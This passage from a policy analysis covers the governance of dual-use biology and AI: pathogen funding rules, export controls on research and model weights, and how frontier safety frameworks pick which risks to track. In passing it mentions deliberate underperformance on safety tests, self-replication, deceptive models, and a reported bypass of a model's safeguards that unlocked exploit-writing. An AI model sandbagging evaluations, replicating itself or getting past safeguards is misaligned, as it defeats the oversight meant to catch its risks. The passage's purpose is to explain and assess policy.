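In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, described the best-known demonstration, in which they set a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 that met their criteria, including known chemical weapons. The team made none of them, and predicting that a molecule is toxic is far from producing a usable weapon. Still, the researchers had not previously thought of their software as dangerous. The 2026 policy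 would not have applied to the experiment, both because the work was entirely computational and because most of the molecules were synthetic chemicals, not biological agents.

Designing a working virus is much harder than designing a molecule. In March 2025 the US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that existing tools could design simple biological structures but not a new virus, partly for lack of suitable data. Later that year scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. These viruses cannot infect people, and the scientists started from a well-studied natural virus, so the result does not refute the National Academies' conclusion about dangerous new pathogens. But it shows that a policy based on what models can do one year may be out of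 date the next. The US government plans to review its policy at least every four years.

Many of the tools are easy to obtain. In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological AI tools and placed 13 in the category of greatest concern. Eight of those 13 were fully open. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or control how they use it.

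In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other executives and scientists warned of the same risk in an open letter about synthetic DNA. According to Nextgov, they saw "a real possibility" that the lack of knowledge holding back would-be attackers "will meaningfully erode". They asked lawmakers to require DNA suppliers to screen orders and keep records.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders is the strongest reason to think another regime could catch what the pathogen policy leaves out. Turning a digital design into a living agent normally requires synthetic DNA, and a supplier can check the order whether the design came from a grant, a company or an anonymous download. The government has begun to require screening for research it funds. Under NIH guidance from 13 November 2026, listed by Harvard Medical School, grant recipients must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers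 that follow the national screening policy by 13 July 2027. The same requirement applies to equipment for making DNA and RNA in their own laboratories by 11 October 2027. But a buyer without federal money can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen, and the letter's signatories want Congress to close this gap. Suppliers also have to recognise a dangerous order, which is harder when the sequence is new.

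Another approach is to control data. Biosecurity researchers have proposed restricting only the small part of biological data from which a model would learn the most about dangerous traits. Some developers already exclude data on viruses that infect humans from their training sets. This offers limited protection if the data is public, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further on that data. Controls would work best on data that scientists have not yet collected or published. The ban on dangerous laboratory research may also help, since those experiments would produce some of the most sensitive data.

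Data controls also have drawbacks, because scientists need data on dangerous viruses to develop vaccines and track outbreaks, and someone has to decide who may see it. The National Academies have held a workshop on how to share computational work on biological agents, but the 2026 policy does not require a data-sharing plan for purely computational projects.

### The British approach

The British funder UKRI includes computation and new methods among the examples of risky research in the June 2026 version of its misuse policy. These examples include using AI in research relevant to pathogens or toxins, such as designing genetic features linked to disease or letting AI plan experiments without human intervention. They also include sharing data on sequences of concern and giving "unrestricted access" to computational tools that may enable risky research.

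The last example is the most significant difference from US policy. UKRI treats the way scientists release a tool as a possible source of harm, separate from any experiment with it. A British team that built an open-weight model for predicting toxin properties would have to consider whether to let anyone download it, while an American team could release the same model without a review under the July policy.

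UKRI is less strict once a risk has been identified. It has no list of banned experiments, and it gives even work towards mirror organisms as an example of research with potential for misuse, without refusing to fund it. Applicants must show that the expected benefits significantly outweigh the risks and consider safer ways to answer the same question. They must also write a risk assessment, which they should review as the project proceeds, and UKRI encourages them to seek independent advice. It can ask for more expert opinion or make a grant conditional on review by a safety committee. UKRI also promises that declaring a risk will not prejudice the funding decision, so applicants have less reason to hide one than American researchers, who could lose a grant if they report that a project may be dangerous gain-of-function work.

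The British statement shows that a funder can include computational research without banning it or listing forbidden models. UKRI does not report how many applicants have declared such risks or changed their plans as a result, so there is no evidence yet that its wider scope leads to better decisions. The statement also depends on researchers and reviewers being able to tell risky models from harmless ones, with little guidance.

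The statement also covers only research that UKRI funds, and it covers tools only where they intersect with the biological and biomedical sciences. A better method for training neural networks might improve every biological model that later uses it, but its inventors would have no reason to mention pathogens in their funding application. Neither country's pathogen policy requires anyone to review a general-purpose language model that a company trains with its own money, even though the model may be able to explain laboratory procedures to a novice. The main check before release may therefore be the biological threshold in the company's own safety framework.

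## Export controls and the exemption for published research

Governments use export controls on goods and information to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals. The controls apply to private companies as well as universities, so they can cover work that falls outside US pathogen policy because no federal agency funds it. A US company may need a licence to email a technical document to a foreign customer, but US export law generally stops applying if the company puts the same document on a public website, where that customer can also read it.

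Export control law is meant to limit the spread of technology, but it exempts publication, which spreads technology most widely. The exemption covers nearly all published AI research. The original justification was that open science strengthens the United States and that the country's rivals were getting most of their American technology in other ways.

### The 1985 directive

The policy dates from the Cold War. The Reagan White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), a directive better known as NSDD-189, called the Eastern Bloc's acquisition of American technology a significant threat. It described university and federal laboratories as a small but significant target of Eastern Bloc intelligence.

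The directive relied on a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's group found that a good deal of US technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to this. The White House warned that the problem might grow as government, universities and industry worked more closely together.

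Under NSDD-189, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency should classify it, preferably before awarding the grant. Otherwise the government may not restrict the research or its publication, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

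Export control law is a statute, so that last phrase leaves some room for other restrictions. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned at the time that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. Officials in the George W. Bush and Obama administrations nevertheless reaffirmed the policy.

Under classification, researchers know before they start whether their work is restricted, but classification suits government-funded work, not research that an AI company funds itself.

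### The current US rules

The Commerce Department controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (current as of August 2026), two exclusions matter most for research.

Section 734.7 excludes published information and software. Something counts as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example from a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The exclusion also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that researchers send to co-authors, editors or conference organisers, provided they intend to make it public if it is accepted. A journal can therefore use foreign reviewers without anyone applying for a licence.

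Section 734.8 excludes technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The results must be of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. NSDD-189 concerned federally funded work at universities and laboratories, but this exclusion has no such limit, so company researchers can use it too. Research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

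This second exclusion matters because US law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Without the exclusion, a professor might need a licence to discuss unpublished results with a foreign doctoral student.

The conditions concern the freedom to publish. A sponsor may review a paper to remove its own proprietary information, or to protect a patent if the review causes only a temporary delay. A result becomes subject to the regulations once the researchers or their employer decide to keep it secret. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so controlled software that a company lends a laboratory for experiments remains controlled.

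The Bureau of Industry and Security still controls some material after it is published. Encryption source code in electronic form remains subject to the regulations, although a printed book of the same code is not. Files that a 3D printer or similar machine can directly turn into certain firearms or their frames also remain controlled after someone posts them online. The US government can therefore narrow the exemption when it considers a kind of published information dangerous enough, but it has not done so for methods of training AI.

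### One training method, shared in different ways

If a US company finds a way to halve the computing power needed to train a language model and writes a description of the method, export controls treat that description differently depending on how the company shares it.

| What the company does | Position under US export rules |
|---|---|
| Emails it to a foreign firm under a confidentiality agreement | Subject to the rules, so the company must check whether it needs a licence |
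| Teaches it to a foreign employee in its US office and plans to keep it secret | Subject to the rules as a possible deemed export |
| Sends it to a foreign co-author of a paper they intend to publish | Outside the rules |
| Posts it on arXiv, a free public archive of research papers | Outside the rules |
| Posts it on arXiv but keeps the accompanying code secret | The description is outside the rules, but the code is subject to them |

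Technology that is subject to the rules doesn't always need a licence. That depends on the technology, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. A general training method might not be on the government's list of controlled technologies, in which case the company could probably email the description to most foreign firms without a licence. The company would be more likely to need one to send it to an organisation on the Commerce Department's restricted list, but that organisation could download the description the same day if the company posted it on arXiv.

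Whether it makes sense to exempt published research but control private transfers depends on what the government wants to prevent. If it wants to stay ahead of a rival, a private transfer may be worse than publication, because it helps only the rival, whereas American companies can also read a public paper. If it wants to stop people from using the method to build a dangerous model, publication is worse because it reaches more people who could build one.

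Officials do not ask how much the method would advance AI in either case. Export controls on information cover the spread of knowledge across borders, but not domestic advances in AI capability. If the company keeps the method secret, uses it only in the United States and employs no foreign nationals on the project, it exports nothing, however powerful the resulting models are.

### The bird flu paper

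The European Union also exempts public information and basic research, but it defines them more narrowly. In 2012 the Dutch government decided that neither exemption covered a paper by Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Fouchier's team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. As few as five mutations could be enough to allow airborne spread, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013). About 60% of people with known H5N1 infections had died, but nearly all of those infected had caught the virus from birds.

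Fouchier submitted the paper to the American journal *Science*. In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended removing details that would help others repeat the work. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting instead recommended full publication, because the results could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain. The US advisers then reviewed a revised manuscript and reversed their position, although a third of them still opposed publication (Enemark 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*).

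The Dutch government then required an export licence. Officials saw this as the only instrument available, according to slides from a 2015 Geneva meeting released by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2021). EU law controlled both H5N1 and the technology for producing it, so sending the manuscript to the United States counted as an export. Publishing without a licence could have meant up to six years in prison, according to *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015).

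Fouchier applied under protest on 24 April 2012 and received the licence three days later. *Science* published the paper in June. The medical centre went to court anyway to challenge the requirement. Charatsis sets out both sides' arguments in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*.

The EU defines basic scientific research as work to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles, "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Fouchier argued that the project met this definition because it aimed to understand how flu viruses become airborne. The government replied that the individual experiments had practical objectives, even if the overall aim was basic. In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem agreed with the government, holding that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal". It also held that scientists could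 not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, and that judges should read the exemptions narrowly because the law exists to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

Fouchier also argued that the information was already public, because other scientists had published the methods years earlier and the mutations had occurred in earlier pandemics. The court answered that the team's choices had produced entirely new results. It accepted that licensing could delay science but gave more weight to stopping the spread of weapons.

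The court's reading of basic research could exclude a great deal of science, because most experiments are designed to make something happen. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that he sometimes wondered whether fundamental research still existed in the life sciences, since researchers think about applications from the start. He noted that Fouchier had at other times described the work as a way to prevent or treat bird flu. A new AI training method would fit the court's idea of basic research even less well, because its inventors usually set out to make models better or cheaper. Even so, the inventors would need a licence only if the EU put such methods on its control list.

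Fouchier would have had a stronger case under the American rules. They define fundamental research by whether scientists ordinarily publish such results, not by whether the work has a practical aim. They also protect a manuscript on its way to publication, whereas the EU's public domain exemption covers only information already made available.

In mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the 2013 judgment without deciding whether the research was basic or whether the government had been entitled to require a licence. The court reasoned that Fouchier had received an unconditional licence, so there was no damage to repair and the lower court should never have heard the case. Van der Bruggen said the common view was that Dutch scientists still had to apply for a licence, and that anyone who objected should go to court before applying.

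Licensing delayed the paper only briefly, and the government attached no conditions. Charatsis suggests that the requirement was really a way to hold back the information while officials weighed the risks, and that it made scientists more aware of possible misuse. Requiring licences routinely would create a lot of work. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 manuscripts a year with information on EU-listed pathogens.

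The list omitted H7N9, a different bird flu virus that had recently killed 43 people in China, and Fouchier told CIDRAP that the ruling would therefore not affect his planned experiments on it. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, objected that export licences were meant for tangible items on a list and that applying them to a manuscript was "a big departure". Some of the law's basic terms are hard to apply to a journal article. For example, a licence normally identifies an end user, but anyone may read a published paper.

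### Controls on model weights

An AI model's weights are the numerical values it learns during training. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's involvement and more easily remove its safeguards. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security brought the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control for the first time through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule.

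The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Officials used training computation as a rough measure of ability. They did not control smaller models because copies already existed worldwide and foreign developers had similar ones. A US company would generally have needed a licence to send a controlled model's weights abroad. There was an exception for companies that met security conditions and were from the United States or 18 partners, such as Japan and Germany. The government would normally have refused licences for most other recipients.

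The rule did not restrict training methods. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that a model's design and code are often public or fairly easy to work out, but of little use without the weights. Rivals who wanted to train their own weights would need thousands of advanced chips, which the United States also controls.

This is a good argument for tolerating the publication of AI methods, but it weakens as the methods improve. The same officials observed that secret algorithmic advances helped closed developers get more out of the same computing resources. If those developers published such advances, a rival with limited chips could use them to train a better model. Publishing efficiency gains, which Mertens and colleagues found to be large below the frontier, therefore undoes part of what chip controls achieve, but the export rules account only for the chips.

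Open-weight models were exempt, however capable. At the time, officials knew of no open model trained above the threshold and considered the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. They judged that "for now" the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. Small research groups could use open models to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, independent researchers could examine them for dangers, and small firms had built leading translation tools with them.

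### A threshold that moves with open releases

The rule also exempted closed models that were no better than the best open one. A closed model was controlled only if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and at least as many as were needed to train a model as capable as the best open one.

Suppose three closed models were trained with 2, 5 and 9 × 10^26 operations. If matching the best open model takes 10^26 operations, all three are controlled. If another developer then releases open weights that would take 4 × 10^26 operations to match, the smallest closed model is no longer controlled. After a further release that would take 7 × 10^26, only the largest still is. The closed models have not changed, and no official has reviewed the releases. The exporter could use government guidance to determine which models are still controlled, or ask for an official classification.

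This is a counterfactual test. A thief who can download a strong open model has no reason to steal the weights of a weaker closed one, so controlling the weaker model would burden its developer without protecting anyone. But the open release itself was exempt, so developers of open models, including foreign ones, could decide how capable a model had to be before the United States controlled it. A closed model that could help someone make a biological weapon would have escaped control once an equally capable open model appeared, even though that ability would then have been more widely available.

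The test also measured ability only indirectly, through computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the exemption was for less powerful models, but the rule compared numbers of operations. A company with an unusually efficient secret method might have used fewer than 10^26 operations to train a model stronger than any open one, and it would have needed no licence to export the weights. Better methods also reduce the number of operations needed to match a given open model, so O could fall between releases. Officials accepted that better measures of ability might become available.

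The rule is not in operation. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and the Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (June 2026). The general exclusions for published information and fundamental research are older than the rule and do not depend on it.

### The June 2026 order

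The Diffusion Rule placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. On 12 June 2026, however, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that the company would need a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos or Fable models, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

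Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, another US company had told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The bypass gave users unrestricted access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code that exploits them.

On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the official letter, under which a licence is "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export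 restrictions*, reports that the decision followed a review of the national security concerns. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

The restrictions lasted 18 days, and lifting them did not settle whether the department had the power to impose them. For years it had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the department's website. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now.

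The department relied partly on its authority over emerging technologies and partly on a provision about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for concern about these services, but calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

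A similar order could disrupt research even if nobody intended to export anything. Suppose four researchers at a US university are studying how a closed model behaves, and one of them is Canadian. If the government treats access as an export again, the developer may need a licence before the Canadian can send the model a question. The fundamental research exclusion would allow all four to publish their findings. It would not cover their access to the model, because it does not apply to controlled technology that researchers receive to do their work.

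Developers would have to know who their users are. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. A researcher using a model through a university account might then have to prove citizenship, and a developer in a hurry might again find it easier to block everyone.

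The order did not change the exemption for publication. Customers who pay to use a closed model see its answers but do not receive its weights, so the developer has not published the model. If Anthropic had put the weights on a public website without restrictions, they would apparently have fallen outside the export regulations, and therefore outside the provision on military intelligence, which applies only to items subject to those regulations. Anthropic gave no sign of wanting to do this, and the government might have found another way to stop it. But on an ordinary reading of the rules, the department could more easily restrict a service that the developer can monitor and switch off than a release that nobody can recall.

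A court might not allow publication to cancel a control in this way. Discussing the bird flu paper, Export Law Blog asked whether sensitive material can become fundamental research simply because someone publishes it. The Dutch government argued that publication could not undo an earlier decision to restrict the information. The American rules are more generous, since research that was once restricted can qualify for the exclusion after the restrictions end.

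### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company could therefore serve foreign customers from computers in China, but might need a licence to install the same model on a foreign customer's computers. The Diffusion Rule similarly distinguished between model weights and access to a model, but the later June order did not.

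The draft exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, but only simplifies licensing for other open-source exports. This suggests that a developer might have to apply for a license before first releasing a restricted model, although others could then share it freely. If the final rules work this way, Chinese officials will be able to examine some open releases in advance, which American officials generally cannot do under the publication exclusion.

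The commerce ministry says that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the rules is to prevent misuse. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The simplified procedure could be quick enough to leave open releases largely unaffected, or officials could use it to hold back the strongest models.

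### Openness and the cost of caution

Supporters of the American exemption can point out that a licensing office would find it as hard as any other reviewer to pick out the few AI papers that mattered, and that other countries could publish the same methods anyway. Open research also lets outsiders find mistakes and build defences. A general requirement to license publications would also raise free-speech objections in the United States.

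However, the evidence on how much technology leaks through published research is old. Corson's group studied how technology reached the Soviet Union around 1980, when a foreign laboratory that read an American paper often still needed equipment it could not buy. An AI method can be easier to copy because the paper may come with working code. The finding that open science contributed little to Soviet gains is therefore weak evidence of how much a published training method helps a rival or a malicious user today.

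A more practical criticism is that the rules discourage careful sharing. Enemark proposes that when officials are unsure about a paper, they should be able to license its release to selected readers instead of choosing between censorship and full publication. In the bird flu case, this could have limited the details to health officials and vaccine researchers. Enemark concedes that this would help scientists' careers less than an ordinary paper would. Someone would also have to choose the readers, and the World Health Organization's experts thought setting up such a system would take time.

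Under US export rules, an AI company that shared a risky method only with a dozen vetted safety researchers could face more regulation than one that published everything. Because the method would be neither published nor intended for publication, the company would have to check whether it needed a licence for each foreign researcher. It would not have to check if it posted the method online.

Cautious researchers can submit their work to the US government for review before publication and keep the exclusion, provided they follow the outcome and any resulting controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not require this, so a company that discovers a powerful training method can decide for itself whether to show it to an official before publishing.

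## How AI companies choose the risks their safety frameworks track

Many leading AI developers now have a frontier safety framework, a published policy that states which severe risks they test their models for and what they do if a model reaches a danger level. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies.

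AI companies' safety frameworks cover some downstream effects, since much of the harm they address would come from people misusing a finished model. Each company decides which ones to include. OpenAI tests its models for their ability to help make biological weapons, but its framework does not cover mass persuasion or the gradual loss of jobs. The company has published the criteria it uses to choose which risks to track.

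### From risk category to release

A company first chooses its risk categories and works out how a model could cause severe harm in each. It then sets capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for extra safeguards, and tests its models against them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards and decides whether they are good enough to release the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself when connected to the right tools.

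OpenAI starts with automated tests. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because an attacker might find a way around refusals. OpenAI can also commission slower studies, such as laboratory trials or tests by outside experts. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges whether the model has reached the threshold.

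If it has, staff list the ways someone could still cause the harm and match each one to a safeguard. They might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor users or allow access only to people they trust. The committee recommends release if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision without needing outside approval, and a committee of the board oversees it.

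OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. The other companies have published newer versions of theirs: Google DeepMind and Meta in April 2026, and Anthropic in July 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" its framework. It used the existing thresholds again in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and the 2025 criteria appear to still be in force.

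### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** tests of the capability can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
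4. **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using tools that don't include frontier AI, such as those available in 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

The table below applies the criteria to three harms. OpenAI has not published a breakdown like this for persuasion or jobs, so those two columns are an interpretation.

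| Criterion | Help with a biological weapon | Mass persuasion | Slow loss of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Severe | Yes | Usually not, as defined | Yes, in money |
| Net new | Yes, for novices | Probably, at low cost | Probably, at large scale |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Doubtful | No |

Help with a biological weapon meets every criterion. A novice in 2021 could read scientific papers but usually had no expert to ask when an experiment failed. A model that provides this expert help could let many more people attempt an attack. Such an attack might kill thousands of people, and that harm could not be reversed.

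Severity is the hardest criterion for mass persuasion to meet. Suppose a government uses a model to hold private conversations with ten million foreign voters and changes the result of an election. Nobody has died, and there is no agreed way to put a price on the election. If the new government started a war, the deaths would be severe enough, but they would also depend on many later decisions by other people. The fifth criterion is also hard to meet, because opinions shift over weeks and voters can later remove a government, though they can't undo everything it did. The "net new" criterion is a weaker reason for exclusion. Human propagandists could have written similar messages in 2021, but they couldn't have held ten million individual conversations at low cost, and OpenAI takes cost and scale into account.

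Slow job loss can easily meet OpenAI's severity criterion. If a million workers each lose $60,000 a year for five years, they lose $300 billion in total. Other people may gain from cheaper services, and OpenAI does not specify whether to subtract those gains. The fifth criterion excludes this harm because the losses build up over years and governments have feasible remedies, such as unemployment benefits and retraining. But OpenAI considers only whether a remedy is feasible, not whether any government is likely to adopt it.

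A safety framework can leave out a very severe harm because it is hard to measure. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its tracked categories in 2025, partly because it could not fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It also noted that an attacker would need nuclear material and specialised equipment, which are hard to get. Nuclear risk is now one of five "research categories", which OpenAI studies without holding them to the same thresholds as tracked categories. The others include a model's ability to replicate itself and to underperform deliberately on safety tests, but not persuasion or job loss.

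The criteria also apply to a model's abilities, not to the method used to make it. A training method that improved every later model would have no category of its own. OpenAI would assess the method's effects one model at a time, and only for the abilities on OpenAI's list. The self-improvement category comes closest to covering capability advancement, but it is for AI systems that speed up research, not for better methods that human researchers invent.

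### The removal of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published as a beta (OpenAI, 2023), tracked persuasion as a risk category. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz quotes the Critical threshold for this category, which was content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole. According to Fortune (2025), the company planned to handle these risks through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and watching for violations.

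Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed that society had to respond to persuasive AI but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. His objection is most convincing at the old Critical level, where a model could persuade almost anyone. Such a model could presumably talk a laboratory worker into handing over a pathogen, so OpenAI could no longer leave persuasion out on the grounds that the harm is not severe enough. OpenAI's research category on long-range autonomy covers a small part of this problem, since it includes models that deceive people to carry out an attack.

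Terms of service can stop a customer who runs a forbidden campaign, but they do little about the combined effect of millions of permitted conversations.

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice five months later, adding harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes situations. At least one company therefore thought it could define a dangerous level of persuasion well enough to look for it.

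OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a risk alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI (2026) says this document explains how its practices match new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI thus seems to have restored a risk that its own criteria had removed because of these requirements, though only in the document it wrote to address them.

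### How severe is severe enough

OpenAI is unusual in giving numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers "catastrophic risk", which it describes as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning, not as any law defines it.

The difference could matter for a cyberattack that costs $300 billion but kills nobody. It would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but whether it destabilised global systems would be a matter of judgment. Cyberattacks are also one of OpenAI's three tracked categories, but they have no threshold of their own among Anthropic's four, which cover known chemical or biological weapons, new chemical or biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and automated research.

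Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "severe risks." In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta starts from threat scenarios that could produce a catastrophic outcome and asks how much a model would contribute to them.

It is often unclear whether many smaller harms can be added together to reach a framework's threshold. If a model helped criminals carry out 100 attacks that each killed 30 people, 3,000 people would die, but no single attack would reach OpenAI's minimum. OpenAI's definition does not require the harm to come from a single event, and in cybersecurity the company is also concerned about an increase in ordinary attacks. A reviewer could therefore count the total, but would need to predict how often criminals would use the model.

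### What a company compares its model with

A counterfactual test needs a baseline, which is the situation the company imagines without its model. The choice of baseline can decide the result.

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for its High threshold in biology. The company considers how much the model would help a novice compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. In both cases, the release of other strong models since then does not make a new model look safer.

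Meta's earlier framework set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, but the 2026 version sets them by whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one. Under the earlier wording, a company could argue that its model was below the threshold because a rival's model would do just as well. That argument is weaker under the new wording, since a model can contribute substantially even when attackers have an alternative.

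An example with invented figures illustrates the danger of a moving baseline. Suppose an attempt to make a certain weapon has a 1% chance of success without AI. Five companies release models in turn, each a little more helpful than the last, and attackers always use the best one. Each company adds safeguards only if its model raises the chance of success by more than 0.5 percentage points.

| Release | Chance of success | Increase over the best existing model | Increase over no AI |
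|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Company B | 1.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Company C | 2.2% | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Company D | 2.6% | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Company E | 3.0% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |

If every company compares its model with the best one already available, none of them has to add safeguards, even though the chance of success triples, from one expected success in 100 attempts to three. Each company has applied its rule correctly, and none has had to report the total increase. If the baseline were fixed, Company B would already have exceeded the limit.

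A moving baseline makes sense when anyone can download an equally capable model, as US officials assumed in the AI Diffusion Rule. It makes less sense when the other model is also a closed service, because its developer could still add safeguards or withdraw it. Two companies could each justify weak safeguards by pointing to the other, even though together they could reduce the risk.

### When a competitor releases a similar model

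OpenAI's fixed baseline settles whether a model has reached a threshold, but its decision on safeguards also takes competitors into account. The Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that already exists because of other companies' models. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

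- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

These conditions prevent OpenAI from matching the least careful company, but they allow it to come close. Suppose its safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could drop to 50% and still satisfy the third condition. Only the first condition could then prevent the drop, and whether it does depends on what OpenAI considers a meaningful increase. In the five-company example, each company might have considered 0.4 points too small to matter.

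Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 because of competitors. The first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic said it could not commit to the second list alone. It reasoned that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

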